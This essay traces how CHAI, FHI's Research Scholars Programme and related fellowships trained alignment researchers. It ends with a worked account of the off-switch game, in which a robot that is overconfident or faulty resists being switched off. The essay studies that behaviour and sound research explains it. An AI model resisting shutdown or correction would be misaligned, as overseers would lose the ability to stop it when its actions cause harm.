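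Both supervisors wrote papers with their students, which shows a student something of how an expert works. Legg's account of the handwritten notes is the clearest evidence of this, and the evidence for Turner is less detailed. Hutter's students had each other for company, whereas many of Turner's peers in alignment were in Berkeley or online.

Working on a supervisor's problem was also risky, because the training was only as relevant as the supervisor's theory. Leike acknowledged that neural networks easily outperformed practical approximations of AIXI, and recommended treating AIXI as a description of strong AI, not as a plan for building it. Students who brought a problem from outside were less tied to one theory, but could spend years on a poorly chosen problem.

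Both kinds of supervision provided an outside test of quality, which was the weakest part of MIRI's training. Referees at established conferences on learning theory and AI reviewed Leike's papers, and Turner won two "spotlights", a distinction for a small share of accepted papers, at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. But a paper could pass this test without contributing much to alignment. One of Turner's spotlights was for the paper that extended AUP to complex environments, and by the end of the PhD Turner considered the method "pointless for AGI alignment".

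## How did the Center for Human-Compatible AI train students and interns?

Alex Turner was determined not to miss the internship at CHAI. Turner had one supervisor at Oregon State, while a student at CHAI in 2020 had several professors and about two dozen other PhD students working on related problems.

### A new centre

Stuart Russell, already well known as co-author of one of the most widely used AI textbooks, launched CHAI at Berkeley in August 2016. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016) records a first grant of $5,555,550 over five years. Russell had about $2.1 million from three other funders, but he had committed most of it or soon would. Open Philanthropy understood that he would not open such a centre without substantial new money.

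The founding team included the computer scientists Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan and the psychologist Tom Griffiths, who were at Berkeley with Russell, and four more computer scientists at Cornell and Michigan.

Training was one of the main reasons for Open Philanthropy's grant to CHAI. Open Philanthropy expected CHAI to make it much easier for researchers to learn about AI safety and perhaps move into it. Its staff gave a 50% chance that in two years CHAI would be spending at least $2 million a year and would have a reasonably good reputation with at least one of their technical advisers. Open Philanthropy later added $200,000 for research by graduate students and postdocs. In 2021 it renewed its support for another five years, partly to expand student training, and a 2024 revision brought the renewal to nearly $12 million.

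In September 2020 Russell counted nine faculty investigators, 18 affiliated professors and around 30 graduate students and postdocs, most of them PhD students. A record six new PhD students arrived that autumn to study with Russell and Dragan. Berkeley's AI admissions committee had also noticed more applicants mentioning CHAI in their statements. The PhD students all had to get into one of the world's strongest computer science departments, so CHAI was choosing among people who were already very able.

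### The assistance game

Russell calls the usual way of building AI the "standard model", in which a designer writes down an objective and the machine pursues it. The cleaning robot that empties its own bin is an example. CHAI's alternative has three principles. The machine's objective is to help people bring about the future they prefer, it is explicitly uncertain what that future is, and it treats people's behaviour as evidence of their preferences.

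An assistance game is a mathematical version of these principles. Its two players, a person and a machine, act in the same environment and share a score that depends on how well things turn out by the person's standards. In the basic version, the person knows those standards and the machine does not. The machine starts by assigning a probability to each possible set of standards, then updates the probabilities as it observes what the person does.

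Suppose the machine thinks a person is equally likely to prefer apples or oranges, and assumes that people take the fruit they prefer nine times out of ten. The person takes an apple. By Bayes' rule,

P(prefers apples | takes an apple) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

The machine can now fetch apples with some confidence. If a mistake would be expensive, it may do better to ask first.

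Because the players share a score, the person gains when the machine learns quickly, and so has a reason to teach it. Someone showing a robot the way across a garden might take an exaggerated detour round the flower bed. A robot that expects to be taught can learn more from the detour than one that assumes the person is just walking. According to CHAI's *Spotlights*, a set of student profiles, this kind of instruction is likely to be much faster than learning by observation alone. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, then a PhD student, published the game with Russell, Abbeel and Dragan in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. The four then used a related game to study when a machine would let a person switch it off.

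The basic game makes several unrealistic assumptions, which made it a good source of thesis problems. A student could drop one assumption, keep the others, and work out what changed. Lawrence Chan and three co-authors studied the case where the person is still learning what they like. Nishant Desai worked with Russell and Andrew Critch, who had moved to CHAI from MIRI, on a machine that serves several people with different beliefs about the world. As an undergraduate, Smitha Milli studied how far a robot should obey someone who sometimes gives orders against their own interests.

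Another project, by Hadfield-Menell, Milli and their advisers, returned to the problem of badly specified objectives. They treated the reward a designer writes down as imperfect evidence of what the designer wants. That reward is probably about right for the situations the designer had in mind during training but may be badly wrong elsewhere, so the machine should become more cautious in unfamiliar surroundings.

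Students could answer each of these questions with a theorem, an algorithm or an experiment that other researchers could check, without having to settle what alignment is. The assistance game gave CHAI's students problems of this kind, as AIXI did for Marcus Hutter's students, but CHAI had more people who could judge the answers.

There were also plenty of open problems. For agents that see only part of their surroundings, a classic result justifies using one component to keep track of the world and another to choose actions. One question on Russell's 2020 list was whether a similar result held for assistance games. Nobody knew, or even knew whether better perception would always make the machine more helpful. Russell also wanted to know when a machine should learn what people prefer and when it should simply imitate them.

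Students could work on topics other than the game. Adam Gleave, for example, was first author of the paper on opponents trained to exploit apparently robust programs. Daniel Filan, who had worked with Hutter's group in Australia, compared aligning an AI system with writing a contract for an employee whose interests differ from the employer's.

### Advising, seminars and courses

Russell's 2020 report lists four kinds of formal training, open to undergraduates and interns as well as PhD students. The first was advising, and students could have several advisers. Hadfield-Menell, for example, had Dragan, Abbeel and Russell. Critch, the affiliated professors and other graduate students also gave advice. The report does not record how often students met their advisers, so it is hard to judge how closely students were supervised, though Berkeley's graduate students had weekly research meetings.

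Gleave later explained why frequent meetings matter in *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, a post he prepared with Alejandro Ortega and Sean McGowan. Testing an idea can take six months, but an experienced mentor can often tell immediately whether it is promising. A student who proposes an idea every week can get useful feedback every week and learn the reasoning behind it. Gleave did his own PhD at CHAI, but he was describing good PhDs in general.

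CHAI also held two seminars a week, one technical and one interdisciplinary. Speakers at the technical seminar included Eric Drexler of FHI and Catherine Olsson, then at OpenAI, as well as professors from Toronto, MIT and elsewhere. Students could therefore hear from people who did not share their advisers' approach.

Graduate courses were less regular. Russell and Dragan taught one on human-compatible AI in spring 2016, before the centre opened. Critch and Russell taught another on the safety and control of artificial general intelligence in autumn 2018. In spring 2020, Russell, two philosophers and an economist taught a third, mainly about making decisions on behalf of many people. Jaime Fisac, a Berkeley PhD student who wanted to make robots safe around people, became interested in CHAI's work through the 2016 course and later co-authored papers on assistance games. Graduate students who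 helped to teach the courses told CHAI that this had improved their understanding of the field.

The fourth activity was selecting and mentoring interns. Mentors reported that it helped them learn to manage people and moved their own research forward.

### Learning from the people nearby

According to Russell, CHAI's graduate students thought the informal side of the centre mattered even more to their development than these four activities. They mentored each other, argued about research, and felt free to work on what they thought was morally important. They also valued contact with the rest of the Berkeley AI Research Lab (BAIR). CHAI had deliberately located itself in BAIR's new shared space, where alignment students worked alongside people building the learning systems they worried about. The pandemic interrupted this in 2020.

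This fits John Wentworth's argument that researchers pass on much of their skill without explaining it, and suggests that senior students did a good deal of the teaching. Gleave describes a similar arrangement in many well-run university labs, where new PhD students work closely with senior students or postdocs before working more independently. He advises students to learn to predict the judgements of as many good researchers as they can, including some besides their official adviser. That was easier at CHAI than in a department with one sympathetic professor.

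CHAI sent most of its papers to the most selective general conferences on AI, machine learning and robotics, because Russell wanted the centre's approach to become normal in AI and not stay within "a relatively small and cloistered AI safety community". Students therefore had to explain their work to referees who might have no interest in advanced AI.

### The internship

CHAI's interns got a shorter version of the same training. CHAI and MIRI recruited jointly for one early summer programme and expected most people to stay twelve weeks. Applicants had to propose a research problem in a page or two. Supervisors would guide the research but not teach the background.

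CHAI's *Congratulations to Our 2017/2018 Intern Cohort!* (2019) lists nine people from two cohorts, including Turner. Interns stayed for a semester, and each could pursue their own project with a PhD student as mentor. CHAI says the mentors saw interns through to publication. At least two of the nine published. Dmitrii Krasheninnikov and Jordan Alexander, with Rohin Shah, Abbeel and Dragan, co-wrote the paper on inferring preferences from a single snapshot of the world, which appeared at a leading machine-learning conference in 2019.

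The programme stayed small for several years. The charity evaluator Founders Pledge, in its recommendation *Center for Human-Compatible AI*, puts the usual number at about seven interns a year. CHAI's *Summer 2020 Interns* (2020) lists eight, all remote. The centre later welcomed 16 interns and collaborators, its largest group up to then, and graduate students again mentored them remotely (CHAI, 2021).

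Applicants needed a background in mathematics and computer science. Machine-learning research experience was a strong advantage, but CHAI (2020) did not require it and also invited software engineers to apply. The 2020 interns were mostly undergraduates and master's students, but also included a PhD student from Warwick and a mathematics graduate who had worked in finance for a few years.

Many of their projects grew out of a mentor's research. Sergei Volodin, a master's student in Switzerland, worked with Gleave on defences against the kind of attack Gleave had published. Stephen Casper, a Harvard undergraduate, worked with Filan on whether the parts of a trained neural network fall into distinct groups. An intern who starts this way does not have to spend the first month finding a question, and the mentor already knows the main difficulties. CHAI later made this the norm. According to *CHAI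 internship applications are open (due Nov 13)*, an undated call probably from after 2021, most interns start without a project in mind, so CHAI matches them with a mentor who has one.

In 2020, CHAI said only that a project "may culminate in a workshop or conference paper". Workshops accept shorter and less finished work than the main conferences, so they suit projects of a few months. *CHAI 2026 Internship Opportunities* describes the usual result as a workshop paper with the intern as first author.

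### Rohin Shah changes field

Shah came to Berkeley to study programming languages with Ras Bodik and worked on program synthesis, in which software writes a program from a description of what it should do. He became convinced that building safe, aligned AI was important (Gilburt and Shah, 2020, *40. AI alignment with Rohin Shah*). He joined CHAI in autumn 2017, at the start of his fourth year. Like Turner, he changed subject mid-PhD, but he could stay at his university, and his new advisers already worked on alignment.

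One of Rohin Shah's first projects at the Center for Human-Compatible AI was about human error. In Future of Life Institute's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and the State of AI Alignment with Rohin Shah* (2018), he gave the example of a graduate student who procrastinates and misses a deadline. A machine that assumes people always act in their own best interests might conclude that graduate students like missing deadlines. It would also never learn to do better than people, because it would assume they were already getting what they want in the best possible way.

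A machine that tries to learn people's biases along with their preferences has to assume something about how people choose, because an earlier theorem shows that behaviour alone cannot separate the two. Someone who takes an apple may like apples and be good at getting them, or may like oranges and be extremely bad at getting them. In the fruit example above, changing the assumed 0.9 to 0.1 makes the same choice of an apple evidence that the person prefers oranges.

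Shah and three colleagues looked for assumptions weaker than perfect rationality. They assumed that people are often close to rational and make similar kinds of mistakes on similar tasks, and they used neural networks to learn those mistakes. In simplified settings, this sometimes worked better than assuming no errors. Shah did not think the results were great and came away thinking the problem was really hard.

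The project also made Shah less optimistic about the broader plan of working out what people value and having a powerful machine pursue it indefinitely. People's present behaviour is weak evidence of what they would want in a very different future. He was more hopeful about machines that do what people want now and change as people do. He was publicly criticising an idea close to the centre of CHAI's work, though he did not reject the assistance game, in which the machine stays uncertain about what people want. CHAI's graduate students said they valued disagreement, and Shah's case suggests that they were free to disagree.

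Shah's dissertation under Dragan and Russell, *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, developed the idea that a snapshot of the world can reveal people's preferences. For instance, an unbroken vase in a busy room suggests that people have taken care to walk around it.

### The Alignment Newsletter

Shah became better known for a newsletter. It began as weekly emails telling CHAI colleagues about new work, and he opened it to the public on 9 April 2018, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI*. He had been at CHAI for only two or three terms by then. Each issue summarised new papers and posts and usually gave an opinion of them. In the first year, the newsletter took him about 15 hours a week.

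CHAI's *Rohin Shah Professionalizes the Alignment Newsletter* (2019) reports that by September 2019 the newsletter had eight active summarisers, a formal application process and the option of pay. A year later, the newsletter had a team of 12, more than 1,700 email subscribers and a Mandarin edition. The team had summarised almost 1,500 papers and listed them all in a public spreadsheet.

Shah's newsletter was useful to people who could not get to Berkeley. It showed beginners what research existed, and Shah's opinions also showed them how a researcher weighs other people's papers. MIRI began keeping most of its new research private in the same year. The newsletter did little to fill that gap, because Shah found agent foundations hard to follow and often left out good work on it.

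### The annual workshops

CHAI's annual workshop brought its students together with researchers from elsewhere. Attendance rose from 30 in 2017 to 50 in 2018, 90 in 2019 and 150 in 2020, when CHAI held the workshop online. Founders Pledge reports 85 attendees for 2019 and puts the cost of meeting in person at about $1,000 per person. CHAI invited people mostly on the recommendation of earlier participants and added some newcomers each year, so the workshop was more useful for joining a network than for discovering the field.

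A little over half of the 2020 participants said the workshop led them to make significant changes to their work. That is a high figure for an online event, but CHAI collected the answers itself and did not publish what the changes were or whether they lasted.

### What students and interns reported

The same caution applies to most of this history, because it comes from CHAI's own accounts. CHAI's director and staff wrote the 2020 report, which praises the informal side of student life, to describe the centre's achievements, and gifts were CHAI's main source of money. Outside assessments are only partly independent. Founders Pledge relied on Open Philanthropy's judgement and repeated CHAI's description of its size, while Open Philanthropy let Berkeley staff review its grant pages before publishing them.

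Interns' comments are favourable, but some were published by organisations with a reason to select them. CHAI quoted Matthew Rahtz, an early intern, as leaving with "a very different view on what kind of research is valuable". This is more informative than ordinary praise, since an apprenticeship should change a newcomer's judgement. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, reports that Neel Nanda took internships at FHI, DeepMind and CHAI instead of going into finance or doing a master's degree. The internships helped Nanda picture a long-term career in AI safety, though its account doesn't separate CHAI's influence from that of the other two. Rachum (2025) wrote *Research update* for personal subscribers and had less reason to flatter anyone. After three years of working alone, Rachum enjoyed sharing an office with 20 other interns, each with a separate line of research. This was well after the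 period when CHAI had seven or eight interns a year.

Gleave gives the fullest account by a former PhD student. He told a reader that he had enjoyed his PhD, with interesting colleagues, almost complete control of his time, and an adviser who wanted good research and not just publications. He was much more critical of PhDs in general, though he did not aim his criticisms at CHAI. He wrote that the quality of mentoring varies greatly, that many students' mental health suffers, and that many waste their freedom on safe, incremental work.

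Gleave also thinks that a PhD normally teaches students to predict whether a project will succeed, but does very little to help them judge whether success would matter for safety. Turner had run into this problem at Oregon State. Gleave makes an exception for programmes where other students or academics care about alignment, because students there are likely to practise making that judgement. Before 2022, CHAI was one of the few places where a PhD student could count on getting that practice.

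## What did the Future of Humanity Institute's Research Scholars Programme offer?

Gleave worried that PhDs do little to teach students to judge whether a project matters. At Oxford, FHI built its Research Scholars Programme (RSP) around that kind of judgement. It paid early-career researchers a salary for two years while they worked out which problems were important and tried some of them. It could offer much less specialist teaching.

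### Why FHI started the programme

Many people applied whenever FHI advertised a job, but Sandberg recalls that the candidates often seemed too narrowly focused and not interested enough in connecting their research with other people's. FHI launched the Research Scholars Programme in 2018 to remedy this. Its director, Owen Cotton-Barratt, had done a PhD in pure mathematics before studying how to make good decisions under great uncertainty.

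In Koehler, Wiblin and Harris's *Owen Cotton-Barratt on epistemic systems & layers of defence* (2020), a podcast interview, Cotton-Barratt said he had also noticed that most of his colleagues at FHI had taken a PhD in something fairly unrelated and changed subject afterwards. He thought that people who wanted to work on FHI's topics should have a more direct way in. In Times Higher Education's *Oxford career oasis gives scholars time to escape tunnel vision* (2021), he blamed the way academic careers work. Researchers who take up a neglected question start without the grants, supervisors and respectful peers that come with an established one, and other academics are slower to give them credit for the work.

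From the start, some people saw the programme as a way into alignment research. *FHI Research Scholars Programme*, a 2018 announcement on LessWrong, told long-time readers who wanted to work on risks from AI that this might be the best opportunity they would get for a good while. A commenter thought it would especially suit people who would otherwise end up working on the favourite topics of whichever PhD supervisors were available. Cotton-Barratt's advertisement, which the announcement quoted, was much broader. In it, he asked whether AI or biotechnology was more likely to transform the world in the next two decades, what humanity might achieve over millions of years, and how the existence of intelligent aliens would affect us. He also promised mentorship in deciding what to work on.

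### Terms, money and admissions

Scholars had two-year contracts with pay based on experience, and FHI expected to be able to get visas for people from abroad. According to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Research Scholars Programme*, they spent most of their time on projects of their own choosing. They all had to do some research but could also advise governments, write software or run workshops, and they didn't have to follow the proposals in their applications. FHI wanted them to learn "macrostrategy", working out how present actions could affect humanity's long-term future.

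FHI also said the programme might not suit people who wanted detailed management. It added that people who already knew what they wanted to work on might do better to start immediately with experts in that field, for example in a PhD, especially if FHI did not study the subject. FHI did study alignment, so someone committed to it could still benefit from the programme, but the typical scholar was expected to be undecided.

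Most of the money came from Open Philanthropy. In 2018 it recommended up to $13.4 million for FHI over three years, and Cotton-Barratt's training programme was one of the three largest items, along with biosecurity and the governance of AI. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — Research Scholars Programme* records about $1.6 million more in May 2020 for hiring future scholars. FHI never spent a large part of the 2018 award, because the university's philosophy faculty restricted its hiring.

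Competition for places was strong. Rose Hadshar, the RSP's project manager, gave the figures in the comments on a post for prospective applicants, *What FHI's Research Scholars Programme is like* (Hadshar, 2020). Nine people started in the first cohort, out of about 150 applicants (6%), and ten in the second, out of about 250 (4%). A few others received offers and turned them down. FHI planned to take eight people in the third cohort, due to start in April 2021.

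Applicants sent FHI a list of questions they were curious about and outlines of two projects they could pursue. FHI gave longlisted applicants a trial task and interviewed the best. It did not require much research experience or a first-class degree. Just under half of the people it took were strangers to everyone on the selection committee. One member of the first cohort had worked at a related organisation in Berlin for about two years, but did not know any of the other eight members even moderately well. FHI therefore recruited beyond the people it already knew, but it still chose a very small group who had already shown promise.

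### The support on offer

Scholars could choose a self-contained project up to four times a year and work on it for six weeks under a supervisor. In their second year they took on a major project of three to six months, meant to produce something useful. A personal adviser met each scholar every fortnight to discuss plans and give feedback. Every quarter, scholars reviewed their progress with an advisory board whose members they had picked. They presented unfinished work to each other at fortnightly seminars and, before the pandemic, ate lunch with FHI's researchers.

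Scholars had a good deal of contact with their supervisors, who helped with projects the scholars had chosen, whereas CHAI's interns often got a question from their mentor. The project cycles were optional, and FHI had developed the programme's structure as it went along. By early 2020 scholars had complained several times that they wanted more structure, and Cotton-Barratt told Koehler and colleagues that he had often ended up agreeing with them. Even so, FHI expected people to get more from the environment than from any of the formal arrangements.

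Scholars had little formal teaching. Cotton-Barratt acknowledged in the podcast that master's programmes usually offer more, and that FHI was not well set up to provide it. In *AMA* (Cotton-Barratt, 2020), an online question session, he explained that scholars could go to most Oxford lectures but would not generally get academic credit and might not get into the accompanying classes.

In the same session, a questioner suggested that effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good, had many potentially good researchers but too few people to mentor them. Cotton-Barratt broadly agreed. He saw mentoring as "a thousand small things", so he thought people would often learn more from several good mentors than from one. He believed intuitions about what is important would be hard to pick up outside the movement, but for specialist knowledge he recommended spending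 part of a career with leading experts elsewhere. He had designed the RSP to complement such experience, which makes sense for scholars who already have a PhD but less so for those straight from an undergraduate degree, who did not yet have that experience.

### What scholars reported

Hadshar's post consisted mainly of comments from the scholars. About 11 of the 19 replied to a set of questions, and Hadshar chose which answers to publish and lightly edited some of them. Hadshar warned that the sample was probably not representative. The answers were also likely to be positive, because the post was meant to help people decide whether to apply and FHI still employed many of the scholars.

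Most scholars were positive about the programme. They liked their freedom, the conversations at FHI, and the people they met. Several were grateful for time to work on their health or to grow in other ways, and one called joining "the best career decision I could have made at the time". Another said, with some irony, that the programme had done much more for personal growth and "soft skills" than for their career or their impact on the world.

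The complaints are more informative, since Hadshar had no obvious reason to include them except candour. One scholar advised, "Expect a fair amount of freedom, but little guidance or structure." The fullest account came from someone who had written a master's thesis in mathematics with very little supervision and had expected to manage just as well at FHI. In mathematics, this scholar had years of experience, peers who could help assess the work, and a supervisor who had pointed out which theorem to aim for. Original ideas were hard to find, but it was clear whether a proof was valid. At FHI, the scholar could use any method from any discipline, and often could not tell whether a paper was good or whether the work was going at a reasonable pace.

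The Future of Humanity Institute's Research Scholars Programme let scholars make most of their own choices from the first day, although FHI, like John Wentworth, believed that people need less structure as they progress.

Other scholars missed having experts in their own subject. One of the few philosophers sometimes felt isolated and would have liked "more senior people" who could give specific guidance. A scholar from another field sometimes felt the same, and expected this to be common among people who came hoping to study a narrow subject in depth. Another found the range of age and research experience in the cohort uncomfortable. A few said there were too many talks, seminars and reading groups, which left less time for their own work.

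The RSP's strongest point as an apprenticeship was its peer group, although a scholar's peers were often working on something quite different. Scholars could see how experienced researchers think, over lunch and in seminars, and they got regular feedback, though not always from someone who knew their subject. Six-week cycles limited the size of a problem, but scholars still had to find a problem worth spending that time on.

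### How much of the work was on alignment?

FHI lists 15 pieces of research that scholars wrote or co-wrote during the programme. Going by their titles, five are about dangerous pathogens or the pandemic, four are about alignment, three are about the governance and ethics of AI, and one is about predicting the performance of future language models. The remaining two deal with moral uncertainty and with ways of preventing human extinction.

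The best known of the four on alignment is "Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019), which the MIRI intern Evan Hubinger wrote with four others, including the RSP scholar Chris van Merwijk. Ondrej Bajgar wrote the working paper "Shared Safety Module". Jennifer Lin wrote about transparency and the safety of artificial general intelligence, and Lukas Finnveden wrote about whether a system trained to make predictions could have an objective that its designers would be happy for it to achieve fully.

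Four scholars therefore had an identifiable alignment project, while the first two cohorts together had 19 members. The real number may well be higher, because FHI deliberately left its list incomplete and scholars did a lot of work that never became public. But the other evidence also suggests that alignment was a minority interest. When Hadshar asked what people were doing, the published answers covered how unequal charitable opportunities are, the effects of AI on human autonomy, molecular manufacturing, and possible paths to transformative AI. During the pandemic, scholars advised the Czech and British governments.

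FHI had a separate AI Alignment Fellowship, which *Open Positions at FHI* describes as a visit of three months or more for research on the theory or design of human-aligned AI. People who already had an alignment project could apply for the fellowship instead. The RSP was more useful for people who might choose alignment after exploring their options, and a few scholars evidently did work on it. One of them, van Merwijk, then joined FHI's AI safety team, as FHI announced in *Next steps for departing research scholars*.

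Scholars also helped other newcomers. In 2019 some of them ran or helped to run the Human-aligned AI Summer School, and others visited CHAI.

Alignment projects in the programme received less outside review than projects in other subjects. Scholars working on biology published in *Science* and *Health Security*, and a paper on early warning signs for the governance of AI won a best-paper award. FHI lists the four alignment pieces as a preprint, a working paper and two posts on the Alignment Forum. The posts needed no approval before they appeared, though forum readers could criticise them and knew the subject better than most conference referees would have.

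Cotton-Barratt thought that competition for academic credit makes people investigate an idea properly and look for the clearest way to explain it, which saves later readers time. He thought it also discourages them from sharing early ideas, in case someone else publishes first. He hoped to find a way to get more of the benefit with less of the harm. The RSP's scholars were free to share whatever they liked, but had to rely mostly on their own discipline to investigate ideas properly and explain them clearly.

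### Six weeks in the summer of 2020

FHI also had a much shorter programme, the Summer Research Fellowship, for people who could not commit to the two-year RSP or could not get into it. It grew out of a fellowship that the Centre for Effective Altruism no longer wanted to run. In its call for applications, *FHI Summer Research Fellowship*, FHI planned to bring six to twelve people to Oxford and have members of the RSP mentor them. When the pandemic closed the office, Hadshar and Eliana Lorch, a research scholar, ran the fellowship online instead, which let them take 27 of about 300 applicants.

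*Review of FHI's Summer Research Fellowship 2020*, the organisers' own account, reports that thirteen fellows worked on AI governance and only three on technical AI safety. The others worked on biosecurity, policy and broad questions about the future. The fellows ranged from undergraduates to postdocs. By default, each had a research project and a mentor, although three had no formal mentor.

Most mentors met their fellows once a week for 30 to 60 minutes. On a scale where −1 meant harmful and 2 meant very valuable, fellows rated mentoring 1.73 on average, the highest score for any part of the programme. Introductions to FHI's researchers came next, at 1.67. A default online office, which the organisers set up without much thought, scored 0.06.

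Eight fellows thought a mentor with more expertise in their subject could have helped them more, though all eight still called their mentoring valuable or very valuable. The organisers concluded that such expertise was desirable but not essential. That may be true for a beginner's six-week project, because a beginner can learn a lot from anyone with research experience. It seems less likely for two years' work, and the RSP scholars who missed having senior specialists are some evidence against it.

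Despite the supposed shortage of mentors, the organisers found 18 volunteers for 24 fellows just by asking people they knew at FHI, MIRI, OpenAI and elsewhere. At least ten more would probably have agreed if a fellow had been working on the right topic. Researchers were evidently willing to give a beginner an hour a week for part of a summer, but it is unclear whether they would have done so for the years that an apprenticeship in a difficult subject takes.

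The organisers estimated that the fellowship took up about 700 to 760 hours of other people's time, or 26 to 28 hours for each fellow. They spent the largest share themselves, about 280 hours. Mentors spent roughly 170 hours and other researchers about 100 in conversations with fellows. Most of the rest went on administration and reading applications. Fellows normally received a stipend of £750.

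Eight fellows, most of whom had little earlier experience, gained significant research skills. The typical fellow started the summer knowing five people with more experience of long-term questions whom they could comfortably ask for advice, and met six more. One fellow got a paid research job with their mentor, and another won two grants to continue. Fellows rated the fellowship an average of 8.6 out of 10 when comparing it with what they would otherwise have done. Two fellows later published a paper on vaccine development that they had worked on that summer.

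Fifteen fellows also reported some difficulty with their mental health, though this was during a pandemic and 12 of them said the fellowship had also supported them. Four thought the fellowship had contributed to their difficulties, two of them because of open-ended commitments and unclear paths to success. The scholar from mathematics had struggled with much the same thing in the RSP.

Hadshar and Lorch concluded that the fellowship was clearly worthwhile but not clearly an outstanding success. The previous summer's fellowship, held in person with 11 fellows, had produced proportionally more obvious successes by the same stage. They also admitted that they had not considered how to encourage criticism, for instance by allowing anonymous answers, so their results probably look too favourable.

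Fellows had weekly feedback and many peers, and a mentor could help them narrow a project. They saw less of how experts work than they would have in Oxford, since they met FHI's researchers mostly in scheduled calls and seminars. They gave their final talks to colleagues, so their work received little outside scrutiny. The organisers thought six weeks was slightly too short for a research project, but they expected most of the benefit to come from changes in career plans, new contacts, and knowledge and skills rather than from finished research. CHAI's interns stayed at least about twice as long and had a better chance of finishing a paper.

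### Scholarships for doctoral students

FHI's third offer, launched in 2018, was scholarships for the DPhil, Oxford's name for a PhD. Other parts of the university provided most of the training. The University of Oxford's *Future of Humanity Institute Scholarship Programme* announced up to eight scholarships for students starting in 2019–20, with full funding, a desk at FHI and the chance to take part in the RSP. In February 2020 Open Philanthropy recommended a further $939,263 for *Future of Humanity Institute — New DPhil Positions*.

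Candidates first had to get into an Oxford department through the usual admissions process, and their supervisor did not need any connection with FHI. Students therefore had ordinary PhD supervision in their department and, at FHI, people who cared whether the problem mattered. Alex Turner had mostly had to look for such people in other cities or online.

Examiners and referees would test the work, as with any doctorate. The weak point was expert feedback on alignment, which depended on whether the supervisor knew the subject or someone at FHI took an interest. FHI did not reserve the money for alignment, and Sandberg mentions students of law, engineering, computer science, clinical medicine and zoology. A computer scientist could get all five parts of an apprenticeship this way, and for longer than the RSP lasted, but first had to win a place at Oxford and find a suitable supervisor.

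## Did academic training change what became of an idea?

Several of alignment's best-known ideas began as informal arguments or as problems at MIRI, and researchers with university posts or supervisors later turned them into theorems. Examples include the questions of how to build a machine that lets people switch it off, how programs might cooperate after reading each other's code, and whether most goals give an agent a reason to gain power. In each case, the researchers proved exact results about a narrower question than the original. These cases are prominent because they succeeded, so they cannot show what usually happens to an idea at a university. No one knows what MIRI would have made of the same ideas with more time.

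### The off switch

In 2015 Nate Soares of MIRI and three co-authors set out the problem of corrigibility in a workshop paper. An AI system with almost any goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it can't achieve the goal once it is off. Soares and his co-authors wanted a system without that reason, and Carey (2017) lists their four requirements for it in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. The system should have an incentive to shut down when someone presses its shutdown button, no incentive to stop people from pressing the button, and no incentive to press the button itself. If it builds other systems, those should obey shutdown commands too.

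Their main idea was to adjust the system's goal so that it would neither gain nor lose by being off. According to *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), this at best produced a robot with no preference between disabling its switch and turning itself off. Everitt and colleagues call this approach indifference and describe two alternatives: an agent that behaves as if shutdown will never happen, and one that is uncertain about its own goal. Hadfield-Menell and his three advisers chose uncertainty, which was already the basis of their assistance game.

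In the off-switch game, a robot's objective is to benefit a person as much as possible, but it is uncertain about U, the value of its planned action to that person. The robot can act immediately, which gives the person U, or switch itself off, which gives 0. It can also announce the plan and wait for the person to either allow the action or switch the robot off.

A rational person who knows U will let the robot go ahead if U is positive and switch it off if U is negative. The person therefore ends up with whichever is larger, U or 0, and waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)] on average. Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0. The same must hold for the averages, so

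E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The right-hand side is the best the robot can do without asking. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

Suppose the robot thinks U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4.

- Acting immediately is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2.
- Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The robot gains 4 by waiting because the person will stop it in exactly the cases where it would do harm. This is an example of a general result in decision theory, that free information never makes a rational decision-maker worse off on average.

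The argument works only if the robot treats the person's choice as information. If lightning might hit the switch at random, the robot would learn nothing about U by waiting for it, and could do at least as well by choosing for itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this case to the indifference that Soares's group had found.

People also make mistakes. If the person in the example makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth

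0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) + 0.4 × (−10) × e = 6 − 10e

This is more than 2 only when e is below 0.4. If the person is less reliable than that, the robot does better by ignoring them. In the paper's example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer its passenger a big red off switch.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a more realistic model in which people make more mistakes when less is at stake. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its gain from waiting is

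Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that the person lets the robot act, π′ is how steeply that probability rises with U, and C is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is very uncertain and the person's choices follow U closely. The second term is what the robot would lose if the person overruled it at random.

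A robot that is less sure than its evidence warrants is less useful, so designers should not simply make it as uncertain as possible. In the paper's simulations, such a robot lost more value when it had more actions to choose from.

#### When the robot is wrong about what it knows

A robot that is sure of U has nothing to learn from the person. If it is certain that U is +10, acting is worth 10 and waiting is worth 10(1 − e), where e is the chance of human error, so any chance of error makes waiting worse. The paper also proves this. If the robot is certain but wrong, it will resist shutdown when people most need the switch.

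CHAI accepted the objection. In the 2020 progress report, Russell and CHAI's staff acknowledged that a robot with a badly chosen prior (its starting beliefs) could wrongly conclude that it knew people's preferences perfectly, and then resist. They claimed only to have "taken a bite out of" the problem.

Ryan Carey had made a similar criticism in detail three years earlier, with MIRI's support. In Carey's example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The risky action is therefore worth either 2 or −50, and the person knows which. One robot in ten has a programming error that reverses a sign, so it calculates the value as 2 + 52θ. Since that is always at least 2, the robot takes the risky action whatever the person recommends.

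In 5% of cases, the robot is faulty and θ is 1, and these cases alone lower the average outcome by 2.5. No outcome in the game is worth more than 2, so no instructions from the person can make the average positive. Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the faulty robot has no incentive to obey it.

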